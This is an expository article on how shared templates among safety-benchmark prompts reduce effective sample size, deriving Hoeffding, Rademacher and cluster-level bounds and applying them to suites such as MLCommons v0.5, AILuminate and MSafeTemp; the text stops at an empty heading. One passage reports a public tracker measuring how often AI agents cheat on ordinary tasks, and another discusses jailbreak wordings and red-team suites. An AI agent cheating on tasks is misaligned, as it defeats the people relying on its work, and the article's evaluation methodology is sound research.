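# Generalisation bounds and effective sample size when safety-evaluation prompts share templates

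## What does a benchmark error rate guarantee, and why do templates matter?

A safety benchmark is a fixed collection of prompts that testers send to a language model to measure how often it responds unsafely. Some contain plain harmful requests, and red-team suites add prompts that try to trick the model past its safeguards. The result is usually a single percentage, such as the share of harmful requests that the model answered. Developers look at it when deciding whether to release a model, and companies look at it when choosing which model to buy.

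A benchmark error rate matters mainly as evidence about prompts outside the benchmark, since real users write their own. Statistical learning theory, which studies how closely a finite sample reflects its source, provides guarantees for this inference, but the standard ones assume that every prompt is drawn independently. Benchmark prompts often aren't independent, because many come from a template, a pattern that the builders turn into several prompts by filling slots, paraphrasing or translating. A model that fails on one prompt from a template tends to fail on others from it. A thousand such prompts therefore carry less information than a thousand independent ones, and a guarantee that treats them as independent is too strong.

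### The guarantee for a single model

The observed error rate, p̂, is the share of benchmark items on which the model fails. The population error rate, p, is the expected failure rate on a new item from the distribution that the benchmark represents, which is an idealisation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an infinite, unseen population, and every error bar on a benchmark score depends on a similar assumption.

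The usual assumption is that benchmark items are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they all come from the same distribution and no draw influences another. A confidence guarantee then takes the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the observed and population error rates differ by no more than ε." The probability is over the random draw of prompts. If δ is 0.05 and many teams each built a benchmark from the same distribution and tested the same model, at least 95% of them would get an observed error rate within ε of the population rate.

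Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, turns this form into numbers. For n independent scores that all lie between 0 and 1,

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the half-width of a two-sided interval:

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

For 1,000 independent prompts and 95% confidence, the margin of error is √(ln(2/0.05)/2,000), or about 0.043. If a model fails on 50 of the prompts, its population error rate is therefore between 0.7% and 9.3% at that confidence level. Halving the width of this interval takes four times as many prompts.

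That interval is wide, and other methods give narrower ones. Miller recommends a standard error based on the central limit theorem, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) for pass-or-fail scores, which here gives roughly 5% plus or minus 1.4 points. The gap grows when failures are rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) works through a case of 4 failures in 328 prompts, for which the exact binomial interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09% if the prompts are independent; Hoeffding's inequality would put the upper end near 8.7%. Hoeffding's interval is wider because it ignores the observed rate and allows for the largest possible variance, but it holds at every sample size and for graded scores as well as pass-or-fail ones. All three methods require independence, so switching between them does not correct for shared templates. Hoeffding's inequality also has a short proof, in which one can identify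 the step that fails when prompts share templates.

The formula does not depend on the model's training data or number of parameters, provided that the model was fixed before anyone looked at its results on these prompts. For one such model, Hoeffding's inequality is sufficient, and the more complex tools of learning theory add nothing. The inequality accounts only for the random error from sampling prompts. A "failure" is whatever the benchmark's judge labels as one, and the judge, usually another language model, makes mistakes that adding prompts will not average away.

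### Choosing among several models, or infinitely many

The calculation changes when people use the results to choose which model to look at. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores 56 models on refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, with the aim of helping users choose among them. Suppose all 56 had a population error rate of 5%, each was tested on 1,000 independent prompts, and their scores varied independently. The lowest observed error rate would be about 3.5% on average, by luck alone. The conditions for the one-model formula would not hold for a model that a user picked because it scored best.

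The repair is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. If each of K models has a chance of at most δ/K of an observed rate more than ε from the truth, then the chance that any of them does is at most δ. Replacing δ by δ/K in Hoeffding's formula gives

ε = √( ln(2K/δ) / (2n) ),

which for 1,000 prompts is 0.062 with 56 models, 0.073 with a thousand and 0.094 with a million. The cost rises slowly because K sits inside a logarithm. The models may all take the same prompts, since the union bound places no condition on how the events relate to each other. What it does require is an honest K, one that includes every checkpoint or variant that the developer would have put forward had it scored better. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) examines leaderboards where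 outsiders do not know that number. Its main audit resamples test items as if they were independent, and it leaves template dependence within GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, out of the model. Correcting for selection and correcting for dependence are separate jobs, and doing the first does not do the second.

The union bound is useless when a developer tunes a model against the benchmark, for instance by adjusting its weights or moving the threshold of a safety filter until the score improves, because the candidates then form a continuum and K is infinite. The developer instead needs uniform convergence, a guarantee that observed and population error rates are close for every model in a class at once, including the one the tuning selects. Any such guarantee requires a measure of how rich the class is.

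Rademacher complexity is the most common one. Flip a fair coin for every item and attach a plus sign or a minus sign accordingly. For each model in the class, multiply its score on each item (1 for a failure, 0 for a pass) by that item's sign, and average over the items. Note the highest value that any model in the class reaches. The average of this highest value over all possible coin flips is the empirical Rademacher complexity of the class F on the sample:

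R̂(F) = E[ sup over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(zᵢ) ],

where zᵢ is the i-th item, f(zᵢ) the model's score on it, and σᵢ its random sign. Averaging again over samples gives R(F). The signs are noise by construction. A class with a member to match almost any string of signs can also match the accidents of a particular benchmark, and a low observed error rate from such a class is weak evidence.

We can illustrate this with two items, where model A fails only the first and model B fails only the second. We compare three classes: one containing only A, one containing A and B, and one containing all four possible patterns of failure.

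| Signs | A alone | A and B | All four patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| + − | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| − + | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| − − | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

A class containing a single model has complexity zero, because the model is the same whatever the signs are. The unrestricted class has complexity 1/2 for any number of items, because it always contains a model that fails on exactly the items with positive signs.

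Peter Bartlett and Shahar Mendelson built the standard guarantee on this quantity in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (2002). In the form now usual in textbooks (the original has larger constants), it holds with probability at least 1 − δ that every f in F satisfies

p(f) ≤ p̂(f) + 2R(F) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The left side is the population error rate of a model f, and the first term on the right is its observed error rate. The second term accounts for choosing f after seeing the data. It is zero for a single model and 1 for the unrestricted class, where the bound is trivial because no error rate can exceed 1. The third term accounts for chance variation in which prompts were sampled. For 1,000 prompts at 95% confidence it is 0.039, slightly below the two-sided figure of 0.043 because this bound limits the error from one side only. For a single model, the formula reduces to the one-sided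 Hoeffding bound. The factor of 2 comes from a step in the proof that compares the benchmark with a hypothetical second benchmark and swaps items between them one at a time, which requires the items to be independent.

The union bound gives a tighter guarantee for a short list of models. Massart's lemma limits the complexity of a list of K models to √(2 ln K / n). For 56 models and 1,000 prompts, the two extra terms then total about 0.22, compared with 0.062 from the union bound. For large networks tuned freely, the complexity term is often too large for the guarantee to be useful. A practical solution is to keep the test prompts away from the people doing the tuning, which restores the simple case of a model fixed in advance.

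### How prompts come to share a source

In every formula above, n counts independent items. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, the 2026 paper with the 328-prompt example, real benchmarks draw their prompts from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families, so the number of items overstates how much information the benchmark provides. Items with a common source form a cluster, and clusters arise in several ways.

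In slot-filling, the simplest method, the builder writes a sentence with a gap for a substance, a weapon or a group of people and fills the gap from a list. Paraphrase and translation keep the request but change its wording. Miller's example is MGSM, a school mathematics test whose 250 questions appear in several languages, making 2,500 items.

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually direct evidence that such variants of a request tend to fail together. The study put each of 370 harmful requests in five forms (the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages, and an indirect or hypothetical framing) and sent all 1,850 prompts to five models. If the five forms of a request had failed independently at the measured rates, between 26% and 58% of the requests, depending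 on the model, would have drawn an unsafe answer in at least one form. The actual figures were between 12% and 28%. Some of this clustering may come from the Chinese translation software used to produce three of the four rewritten forms.

In the same experiment, between 5% and 13% of the requests were safe in their original wording but unsafe in at least one other wording. A variant therefore adds some information that a copy would not, though less than a new request would.

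Benchmark builders increasingly use a language model to write prompts by expanding a seed prompt, a starting request supplied by a person or a model. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, a model wrote unsafe seed queries for individual safety rules, then a harmless counterpart to each, then a subtler version of the unsafe query disguised as a professional or bureaucratic request. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language benchmark, starts from 269 points of risk in a written policy. Reviewers, helped a little by synthetic drafts, phrased each point once as a question and once as a statement, and further variants are derived from the resulting 538 queries. In both benchmarks, a cluster could contain all the prompts that share a rule or risk point, or only those that share a seed. The choice is not obvious, and it changes the number of clusters.

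Items written by the same person or the same contractor's staff can be related even without a shared template. Writers tend to reuse scenarios and phrasing, and a model that has learned to recognise their style will do well on all the items they wrote. The dataset won't show which items are related in this way unless someone recorded who wrote each one.

Testers can also create a cluster after the benchmark is finished, by running one prompt many times. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks as the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Extra runs measure the cheating rate on those 25 scenarios more precisely, but they don't show how often agents would cheat in a new scenario. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part due to the choice of questions and a part due to randomness in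 the answers, and repetition shrinks only the second part. In an example with question difficulty spread evenly from 0 to 1, unlimited repetition removes at most two thirds of the variance. Miller warns against pooling all the answers as though each came from a separate question. Zhou and colleagues found an extreme case when they gave two models the original wording of their 370 requests five times each, at the setting that minimises randomness. One model worded 98% of its repeat answers differently, but no safe verdict turned unsafe for either model, so the four extra answers to each request added nothing to the score.

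Crossed designs, which pair every task with every attack, are the most awkward. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) forms its pool of candidate prompts this way, applying each of its attack methods to each of 200 harmful goals. Each item is then related both to the items with the same goal and to the items with the same attack. Grouping by either one leaves the other shared across groups, so neither grouping divides the pool into separate clusters.

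### From MLCommons v0.5 to the suites of 2026

*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark that illustrates most of these routes. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academic researchers, built its 43,090 prompts by combining 725 sentence fragments with 32 templates, covering seven categories of hazard. A fragment names a harmful activity or viewpoint. A template turns it into something a user might type, such as a question about how to do the activity, a request for an opinion on it, or a statement that the user intends to do it. Experts wrote every fragment, and two others checked each one. On average, a fragment appears in 59 prompts and a template in more than 1,300. Any two prompts may share a fragment, a template or neither. The design is crossed but incomplete, because templates for activities do not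 fit viewpoints.

Filling in slots multiplied the prompts further, but very unevenly. For malicious users, the hate and child-exploitation categories each rest on 65 fragments. The child-exploitation fragments yield 1,330 prompts, while the hate fragments yield 26,530, twenty times as many and more than three fifths of the whole benchmark, because the builders ran the hate sentences through a list of protected groups. If all 27,250 hate prompts were independent, Hoeffding's inequality would put the hate score within 0.8 percentage points of the truth, but people wrote only 100 fragments to produce them. The large number of hate prompts doesn't give that category extra weight in the overall grade, because v0.5 grades each hazard separately and takes the worst grade.

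Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge all this, writing that the method is "highly scalable but lacks diversity". They released v0.5 as a proof of concept that nobody should use to judge a real system. They also checked the automatic judge, and human annotators agreed with it on 358 of 660 responses it had flagged as unsafe. At that stage, the judge may well have been a bigger problem than the templates.

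*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor, version 1.0, for which MLCommons instead bought prompts from three suppliers, who each wrote about a third. The English set has 24,000 prompts, split at random into 12,000 for practice and 12,000 for official grading, and each half has 1,000 prompts in each of twelve hazard categories. MLCommons keeps the official half confidential to stop developers from tuning against it. The contract asked for novel prompts but let suppliers produce some as variants of a novel seed, as long as they were not essentially the same prompt, which leaves a good deal to judgement. A random split can also put one variant of a seed in the practice half and another in the official half, so that the official variant is no longer quite unseen.

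AILuminate has an unstated number of seeds and three house styles instead of a few dozen templates. This is very probably an improvement, but the published description does not give enough information to calculate its size. Suppliers had to hand over their templates whenever they generated prompts from a seed, so MLCommons should have the records needed for a proper calculation. Ghosh and colleagues list prompt sampling first among their sources of uncertainty, but their error band covers only the judge's mistakes, which they consider the larger source. MLCommons now advertises over 24,000 prompts per language, but adding languages will not settle the size of the improvement, because suppliers were allowed to write prompts in English and translate them.

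Large-scale templating has returned with better tools. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) present MSafeTemp, whose evaluation part expands 200 English seed requests into 216,486 prompts in 60 languages, over a thousand per seed. A language model replaces the harmful words in a request with labelled slots, translates what remains, and writes two paraphrases, so that each request has three templates in each language. Each template then receives up to five sets of harmful fillings, and further branches add harmless counterparts and versions with local references. This variation can expose weaknesses that the seeds alone would miss. The open model Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to none of the 200 English seeds but to 13.7% of the translated variants. However, Neuwinger et al. attribute the size of the corpus to varying each seed rather than collecting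 more seeds, and the number of prompts doesn't show how the model would do on a 201st request. They split the separate training part of the corpus by seed, so that no prompt derived from a test request ends up in the training set. AILuminate's description doesn't mention such a precaution.

The 200 requests come from HarmBench, a widely used collection. Zhang and colleagues start from the same 200, and Zhou and colleagues also took some of their requests from HarmBench. Someone who averages over several suites to get a broader sample may therefore be counting the same requests again in a different form.

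### Fifty templates, twenty variants

The calculations from here on use an artificial benchmark of 1,000 prompts, made from 50 templates with 20 variants each. Its builders drew the templates independently from a large supply, and a fresh item means a variant of a newly drawn template. The benchmark has as many prompts as AILuminate's official set has for one hazard.

Suppose a model fails on 50 of the 1,000 prompts, an observed error rate of 5%. If it fails on one prompt in each template, swapping any template for a similar one would barely change the error rate. But it could instead fail on all 20 variants of two templates, 10 variants of a third, and nothing else. In that case, if the builders had happened to draw two harmless templates in place of the two bad ones, the observed rate would have been 1%. If they had drawn two more bad templates in place of harmless ones, it would have been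 9%. Hoeffding's inequality with n = 1,000 gives the same interval, 0.7% to 9.3%, for both patterns of failure.

The benchmark is equivalent to 50 independent items if the variants of a template always pass or fail together, and to 1,000 if their results are no more alike than those of prompts from different templates. Between those limits, the equivalent number depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ, the correlation between one model's scores on two items from the same template.

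## Which step of the proof fails when prompts share a template, and what can be proved instead?

Testers often don't know ρ, but they can still prove a bound on the population error rate by counting templates instead of prompts. With 50 templates of 20 variants each, this widens the margin of error from 4 percentage points to 19. The proof of the i.i.d. guarantee shows why the margin grows.

### Where the i.i.d. proof uses independence

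For a single model fixed in advance, the proof of Hoeffding's inequality is short. Let Xᵢ be the model's score on item i, and let s be any positive number. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can far exceed its mean, gives

P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−snε) · E[ exp( s Σ (Xᵢ − p) ) ].

If the items are independent, the expectation on the right splits into a product with one factor per item. Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most exp(s²/8). The right side is then at most exp(−snε + ns²/8), which equals exp(−2nε²) when s = 4ε. Doubling this bound covers errors in both directions.

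When prompts share a template, the expectation no longer splits into a product of one factor per item. Suppose that 20 of the items are exact copies, so their scores are always equal. Together they contribute E[exp(20s(X − p))], which Hoeffding's lemma bounds by exp(400s²/8). The i.i.d. formula instead uses 20 factors of exp(s²/8), or exp(20s²/8), so it understates their part of the exponent by a factor of 20.

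When a developer picks the model from a class F after seeing the results, the proof has to control the largest gap in the class,

G = sup over f in F of [ p(f) − p̂(f) ].

A bound on G applies to every model at once. Zhang and Amini (2022) survey guarantees for dependent data in *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence* and give a proof that reduces to the standard one when all items are independent.

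The proof starts by showing that G is usually close to its average over all the benchmarks the builders might have drawn. It uses McDiarmid's inequality (1989), which extends Hoeffding's inequality from averages to other functions of independent items. If replacing item i alone changes a function by at most cᵢ, the function exceeds its mean by t or more with probability at most exp(−2t²/Σcᵢ²). Replacing one of the n prompts changes every model's observed error rate, and therefore G, by at most 1/n. So with probability at least 1 − δ, G exceeds its mean by no more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), which is the last term of the Rademacher bound.

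McDiarmid's argument tracks the expected value of G as the items are revealed one at a time. If the items are independent, each one can shift that expectation only within a range of 1/n. When 20 items share a template, the first one revealed also gives information about the other 19, so it can shift the expectation by as much as 20/n.

The next step is to bound the mean of G. Since p(f) can't be observed, the proof replaces it with the error rate on a ghost sample, an imaginary second benchmark that the same builders draw in the same way. A model's expected error rate on the ghost sample is p(f), so the mean of G is at most the mean of the largest difference, over the class, between the ghost and real error rates. This step still holds when prompts share templates, because it requires only that each ghost item, taken alone, comes from the right distribution and that the two benchmarks are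 independent.

The random signs come from swapping items between the two benchmarks. If all items are independent, exchanging only the i-th real item and the i-th ghost item gives a pair of benchmarks exactly as probable as the original pair. We can therefore decide each exchange by a coin flip without changing the mean. Each exchange reverses the sign of those two items' contribution to the difference, so the coin flips become the random signs σᵢ in Rademacher complexity. Some algebra then separates the real items from the ghost items, and each set contributes R(F), which gives the 2R(F) in the bound.

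Templates break the exchange step, as the simple case of a benchmark with two copies of one prompt shows. Suppose the real benchmark is (a, a) and the ghost benchmark is (b, b), where a and b are different prompts. Swapping only the first items gives (b, a) and (a, b), which the builders could never have drawn because their benchmarks always contain the same prompt twice. The swap also removes any difference in error rate between the two benchmarks, since every model has the same error rate on (b, a) as on (a, b). Independent coin flips cause this cancellation half the time, so the expected size of the signed average is half what it should be.

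Zhang and Amini remark that the swap is valid only among independent items. To prove their own Rademacher bound, they split the sample into sets of independent items, which loosens the bound by an amount that depends on the dependency graph's fractional chromatic number.

### Fifty prompts copied twenty times

The error can be large without showing up in the calculation. Suppose a test set of 1,000 items consists of 50 distinct prompts, drawn independently from a very large supply and each repeated 20 times. The system being tested is a model that answers every harmful request, behind a filter with a list of blocked prompts. A developer can produce any pattern of passes and failures on the 50 prompts by editing the list. The class F consists of the model combined with each possible list.

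An analyst who overlooks the copies gives each of the 1,000 items its own random sign. The 20 signs for each prompt mostly cancel, so their sum is on average only 3.5 away from zero. The best-matching list lets through the prompts whose signs have a positive sum and blocks the others. Its average match, which is the Rademacher complexity of the class, is about 0.088. If each distinct prompt gets one sign instead, nothing cancels and the complexity is 1/2, as for any unrestricted class.

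The bound doubles these figures, to 0.18 and 1. (Some texts score models as +1 or −1 and get the doubled figures directly, as in the lecture slides *Rademacher Complexity*, where a class that can match every pattern has complexity 1.)

Suppose the developer blocks all 50 prompts, so the observed error rate is zero. The item-level calculation adds 0.18 for complexity and 0.04 for sampling, which gives a 95% confidence upper bound of about 21% on the population error rate. The real rate is close to 100%, because the model still answers everything that is not on the list. With one sign per prompt, the complexity term alone is 1, so the bound correctly rules nothing out for a filter that has memorised the test.

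Copying each prompt more times lowers the false item-level limit, to about 3% with 1,000 copies, although the developer has learned nothing new about the filter. This example is a useful test for any bound that is supposed to hold under dependence but still uses the full item count.

Real variants of a template are not exact copies, so a class of models may be able to pass or fail each one separately. Such a class has high complexity even with one sign per item, and its bound is obviously useless. The misleading results come from classes whose models treat a template's variants alike, because the signs then cancel within each template, which lowers the complexity. Zhou and colleagues found that models do tend to behave this way.

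### One observation per template

The repair is to treat each template, with all its variants, as a single observation. Let there be J templates with m variants each, and let Yⱼ(f) be the average score of model f over the variants of template j. If the builders drew the templates independently, the Yⱼ(f) are independent numbers between 0 and 1, each with mean p(f), and the observed error rate is their average. Hoeffding's inequality applies to them directly, with J in place of n:

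ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2J) ).

For 50 templates at 95% confidence, ε is about 0.19. A model that fails on 5% of the 1,000 prompts therefore has a population error rate between 0 and 24%, compared with 0.7% to 9.3% under the i.i.d. formula. The same correction for choosing among 56 models now gives a margin of 0.28 instead of 0.062.

For a tuned model, every step of the Rademacher proof goes through once the unit is a template. Replacing a whole template changes G by at most 1/J. Exchanging a whole real template for a whole ghost template, variants included, gives a pair of benchmarks that the builders could equally well have drawn. One coin flip per template leads to the complexity

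R_J(F) = E[ sup over f in F of (1/J) Σⱼ σⱼ Yⱼ(f) ],

and with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

p(f) ≤ p̂(f) + 2R_J(F) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2J) ).

This is Bartlett and Mendelson's guarantee applied to template averages. The last term is 0.17 for 50 templates, compared with 0.039 for 1,000 independent prompts. The complexity term usually grows too, but not always. If the models in a class differ only in which variants of a template they fail, and not in how many, they all have the same average on each template, so R_J(F) is zero.

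Data for training search engines have the same structure. Each training example is a query with a list of documents, and the queries are independent while the documents for one query are not. An earlier bound by Chapelle and Wu grew with √(m/n) for n queries with m documents each, so longer lists made it worse, and m can be in the hundreds in standard datasets. *Generalization error bounds for learning to rank* (Tewari and Chaudhuri, 2015) gives bounds that shrink with √(1/n) and have no explicit dependence on m, provided that the loss for a list changes little when every document's score changes slightly. A template average meets the same kind of condition, because it cannot change by more than the largest change in any one variant's score. Adding variants therefore neither loosens nor tightens the template-level bound.

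The bound gives 20 variants no more weight than one because, without further information about the variants, it has to cover the case in which they are exact copies. A smaller margin requires evidence that ρ is below 1. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (Zeng, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) shows how weaker dependence can reduce error in a related problem, where each user rates several of a model's answers and each user's ratings form a cluster. The paper's theory allows any dependence within a cluster, even identical observations. The error of its estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of clusters if the dependence is perfect, and can shrink faster if the dependence is weak and the clusters are large.

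The template-level bound still needs independence between templates. If five people each wrote ten of the 50 templates, and each person's habits affect how a model responds, the independent units are the five people. The margin is then 0.61, which is nearly useless. Economists face the same choice of level when they group survey data by zip code, city, county or state. *Nonparametric Regression under Cluster Sampling* (Shimizu, 2024) assumes that the researcher knows the right level, but notes that in practice someone has to choose it, for example by taking the most plausible one. For a crossed design, the only right level is the whole benchmark as one group.

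### Templates of unequal size

Builders seldom write the same number of variants for every template. If template j has mⱼ variants, the share of prompts that a model fails is a weighted average of the template averages, with weights mⱼ/n. Replacing template j can move it by up to mⱼ/n. The sum of squares in McDiarmid's inequality is then Σmⱼ²/n², and the bound for a fixed model becomes

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp( −2ε² · n²/Σmⱼ² ).

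In this bound, n²/Σmⱼ² replaces the number of independent items in Hoeffding's inequality. It equals J, the number of clusters, when all clusters are the same size, and is less than J otherwise. Zhang and Amini's general theorem gives the same result when clusters are separate, because it groups dependent items into one variable that can change the outcome by as much as all its members combined.

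| Benchmark | Prompts | n²/Σm² | Margin at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 templates, 1 variant each | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.043 |
| 200 templates, 5 variants each | 1,000 | 200 | 0.096 |
| 50 templates, 20 variants each | 1,000 | 50 | 0.19 |
| 50 templates, 100 variants each | 5,000 | 50 | 0.19 |
| 25 templates with 30 variants, 25 with 10 | 1,000 | 40 | 0.21 |
| 49 templates with 10 variants, 1 with 510 | 1,000 | 3.8 | 0.70 |

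Moderate imbalance reduces the effective sample size only slightly, but a single dominant template reduces it sharply, because one draw then determines more than half of the score. In the last row, Σm² is 49 × 100 + 510², or 265,000, and dividing a million by that gives an effective sample size of 3.8. If the builders deleted 500 of the 510 variants, they would halve the number of prompts to 500, but the effective sample size would rise to 50 and the margin would fall to 0.19.

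The formula also gives a minimum margin for real benchmarks whose exact cluster sizes are unknown. Neuwinger and colleagues expanded 200 seeds into the evaluation prompts in MSafeTemp. If all those prompts were independent, the margin would be 0.3 percentage points. Treating the seeds as the independent units gives a margin of at least 9.6 points, and more if some seeds have many more variants than others.

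Averaging the scores within each template, then averaging the results with equal weight, restores the count to J without discarding any scores, but it can change what the average measures. Suppose the template with 510 variants has a failure rate of 20% and the other 49 templates have 2%. The model then fails on 11% of the prompts, but the average over templates is 2.4%. The 2.4% figure estimates the failure rate for a new template chosen without regard to size. The 11% figure describes this particular set of prompts, and is a fair estimate for new templates only if a template's size is unrelated to its failure rate.

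That condition underlies the usual assumption that cluster sizes are fixed in advance. Shimizu gives two justifications for the assumption. The first is that the researcher may have set the sizes beforehand, as in a survey of exactly 20 households from each state. This also applies to a builder who orders 20 variants of every template. Otherwise, the researcher can condition every statement on the observed sizes. Shimizu warns that treating sizes as fixed makes it hard to represent an effect of cluster size on the outcome, and suggests analysing large, intermediate and small clusters separately.

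Sizes in a benchmark can easily show such an effect. In MLCommons v0.5, for example, the size of the hate category depended on its subject. The equally weighted average still works in this case. If the builders drew the templates independently and let each one have as many variants as its subject allowed, the template averages are still independent and identically distributed. The equally weighted average does not help if red-teamers kept rewording a template until the model failed, because the results then determined the sizes.

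The theories of Shimizu and of Zeng and colleagues apply in the limit of large samples, and both restrict the largest cluster. Shimizu's assumptions imply that the cluster's share of the data must tend to zero, while Zeng and colleagues require its squared size divided by n to tend to zero. Neither condition sets a threshold for a finite benchmark, but the squared size divided by n is 0.4 for 50 templates with 20 variants each and 260 for the benchmark with one dominant template. Large-sample intervals would be a poor choice for the benchmark with the dominant template.

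### New variants and new templates

The template-level margin of 0.19 applies to prompts from templates that are not in the benchmark. A developer who has just patched a model against 50 jailbreak wordings that circulate online may only want to know how it handles those same wordings with other harmful requests inserted. For that purpose, the item count can be the right sample size.

To separate the two cases, let pⱼ be the model's failure rate over all possible variants of template j, and let p̄ be the average of pⱼ over the templates in the benchmark. Then

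p̂ − p = (p̂ − p̄) + (p̄ − p).

The first bracket is the error from testing only some variants of the known templates, and the second is the error from having only some of the possible templates. If the builders filled each template's slots at random, independently for each variant, then the 1,000 items are independent given the templates. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies, even though the items do not all have the same failure rate. It gives a margin of 0.043 for p̄, so a model that fails on 5% of the prompts has an error rate between 0.7% and 9.3% on new variants of the same 50 templates. The margin for p is still 0.19.

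The same distinction explains the false certificate for the copied prompts. The proof can use a separate sign for each item if the ghost sample keeps the same templates and redraws only the variants, but the resulting guarantee then applies only to p̄. With exact copies, a new variant of a known template is the same prompt, which the filter blocks, so p̄ is zero. The upper limit of 21% is therefore true of p̄, but it does not apply to prompts the filter has not seen.

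Likewise, a held-out test measures performance on new templates only if the split kept all the variants of a template on one side.

Learning theorists call this arrangement two-stage sampling. A task or domain, which is a distribution of examples, is drawn first, and examples are then drawn from it. Jonathan Baxter developed the model in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000) to study how experience with several related tasks helps with another. Baxter found that learning a set of features shared by n tasks requires on the order of k + W/n examples from each task, where k and W depend on the features. Adding tasks therefore reduces the number of examples needed from each, but not below the order of k.

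Templated benchmarks rely on the reverse substitution, using more examples to make up for fewer tasks, and it fails. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, wanted to classify a new patient's blood cells automatically, using cells that experts had labelled from N earlier patients. Each patient is a domain, as each template is in a benchmark. Their loss averages over each patient's cells first and then over patients. Their bound contains one term that shrinks as the number of cells per patient grows and two that shrink only as N grows, at the rate 1/√N, so labelling more cells from the same patients eventually stops helping. The cell term arises because their classifier has to estimate each patient's distribution from the cells. A fixed language model has no such step, so only the 1/√N terms have a counterpart for it. Their proof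 handles the two levels of sampling separately, as the formula for p̂ − p does. It first treats the patients as given and the cells as random, then averages out the cells and treats the patients as random.

All of these guarantees concern the average error rate over templates. An average of 5% may come from scattered failures or from a few templates that fail every time, and an attacker who finds one of those templates can reuse it. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) therefore sets the stricter goal of keeping a model's error rate below a threshold τ on all but a small fraction γ of new domains. In the paper's example, one model has an error rate of 30% on every domain, while another has 0% on half of them and 50% on the rest. Ordinary training selects the second model because its average error rate is lower, at 25%. The paper's method selects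 the first because it minimises the error rate on the worst observed domain.

For this method, with n now standing for the number of observed domains, the fraction of bad domains is at most of the order of

(d log² n + log(1/δ)) / n.

The domain shattering dimension, d, is the size of the largest set of domains that the class can divide into good and bad in every possible way. For each division, the class must contain a model whose error rate is above τ on the bad domains and below τ by a set margin on the good ones. This dimension measures the flexibility of the class across domains, much as the ability to match random signs measures it across items. The guarantee assumes that some model in the class does well on all domains, and that the learner can accurately estimate error rates on the domains it has seen. Dwork, Hu and Shao also prove a nearly matching lower bound, for a slightly enlarged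 family of domains and a slightly stricter threshold. The lower bound holds even if the learner knows each observed domain completely, as it would with unlimited variants of each observed template.

The follow-up, *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026), greatly reduces the number of labelled examples needed. If a model may do badly on a small fraction of the observed domains, the total number of examples no longer has to grow with the number of domains. The number of domains must still grow with the domain shattering dimension. For a benchmark builder who is limited to 1,000 prompts and wants to know about new templates, both these results and the template-level bound favour using as many independent templates as possible, with few variants of each.

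## Do bounds for mixing processes apply to a benchmark?

The template-level bound requires a record of which prompts share a template. Time series usually have no such groups. Successive days on a stock market, for example, resemble each other without falling into separate clusters. Researchers who work with such data instead assume that dependence fades with distance along the sequence. This property, called mixing, is the standard assumption in learning theory for dependent data. Bounds based on mixing don't need template labels, but most benchmarks don't mix at all, and even on a sequence that mixes well, the resulting bound is much weaker than the template-level one.

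### Dependence that fades with distance

There are several versions of the property, and learning theorists mostly use β-mixing. Suppose that someone has seen every item in a sequence Z₁, Z₂, … up to position t. This knowledge may change the probability of an event A that depends only on items from position t + k onwards. The coefficient β(k) takes the largest such change over all events A, averages it over the possible pasts, and uses the worst position t:

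β(k) = sup over t of E[ sup over A of | P(A | Z₁, …, Z_t) − P(A) | ].

β(k) can't exceed 1, and it is 0 if the two parts of the sequence are independent. The sequence is β-mixing if β(k) tends to 0 as the gap k between the parts grows. Most of the bounds also require the sequence to be stationary, which means a stretch of any given length has the same distribution wherever it starts.

An automated red-teamer that writes prompts one after another would meet both conditions if, before each new prompt, it switched with probability 0.05 to a template drawn afresh from a large supply, and otherwise wrote another variant of the current one. Runs of prompts from the same template would average 20 prompts, so 1,000 prompts would contain about 50 templates, as in the artificial benchmark. Earlier prompts can affect those from k positions later onward only if no switch happens in between, which has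 probability 0.95^k. Therefore β(k) is at most 0.95^k, which is 0.36 at a distance of 20 and 0.006 at a distance of 100.

### Yu's blocking argument

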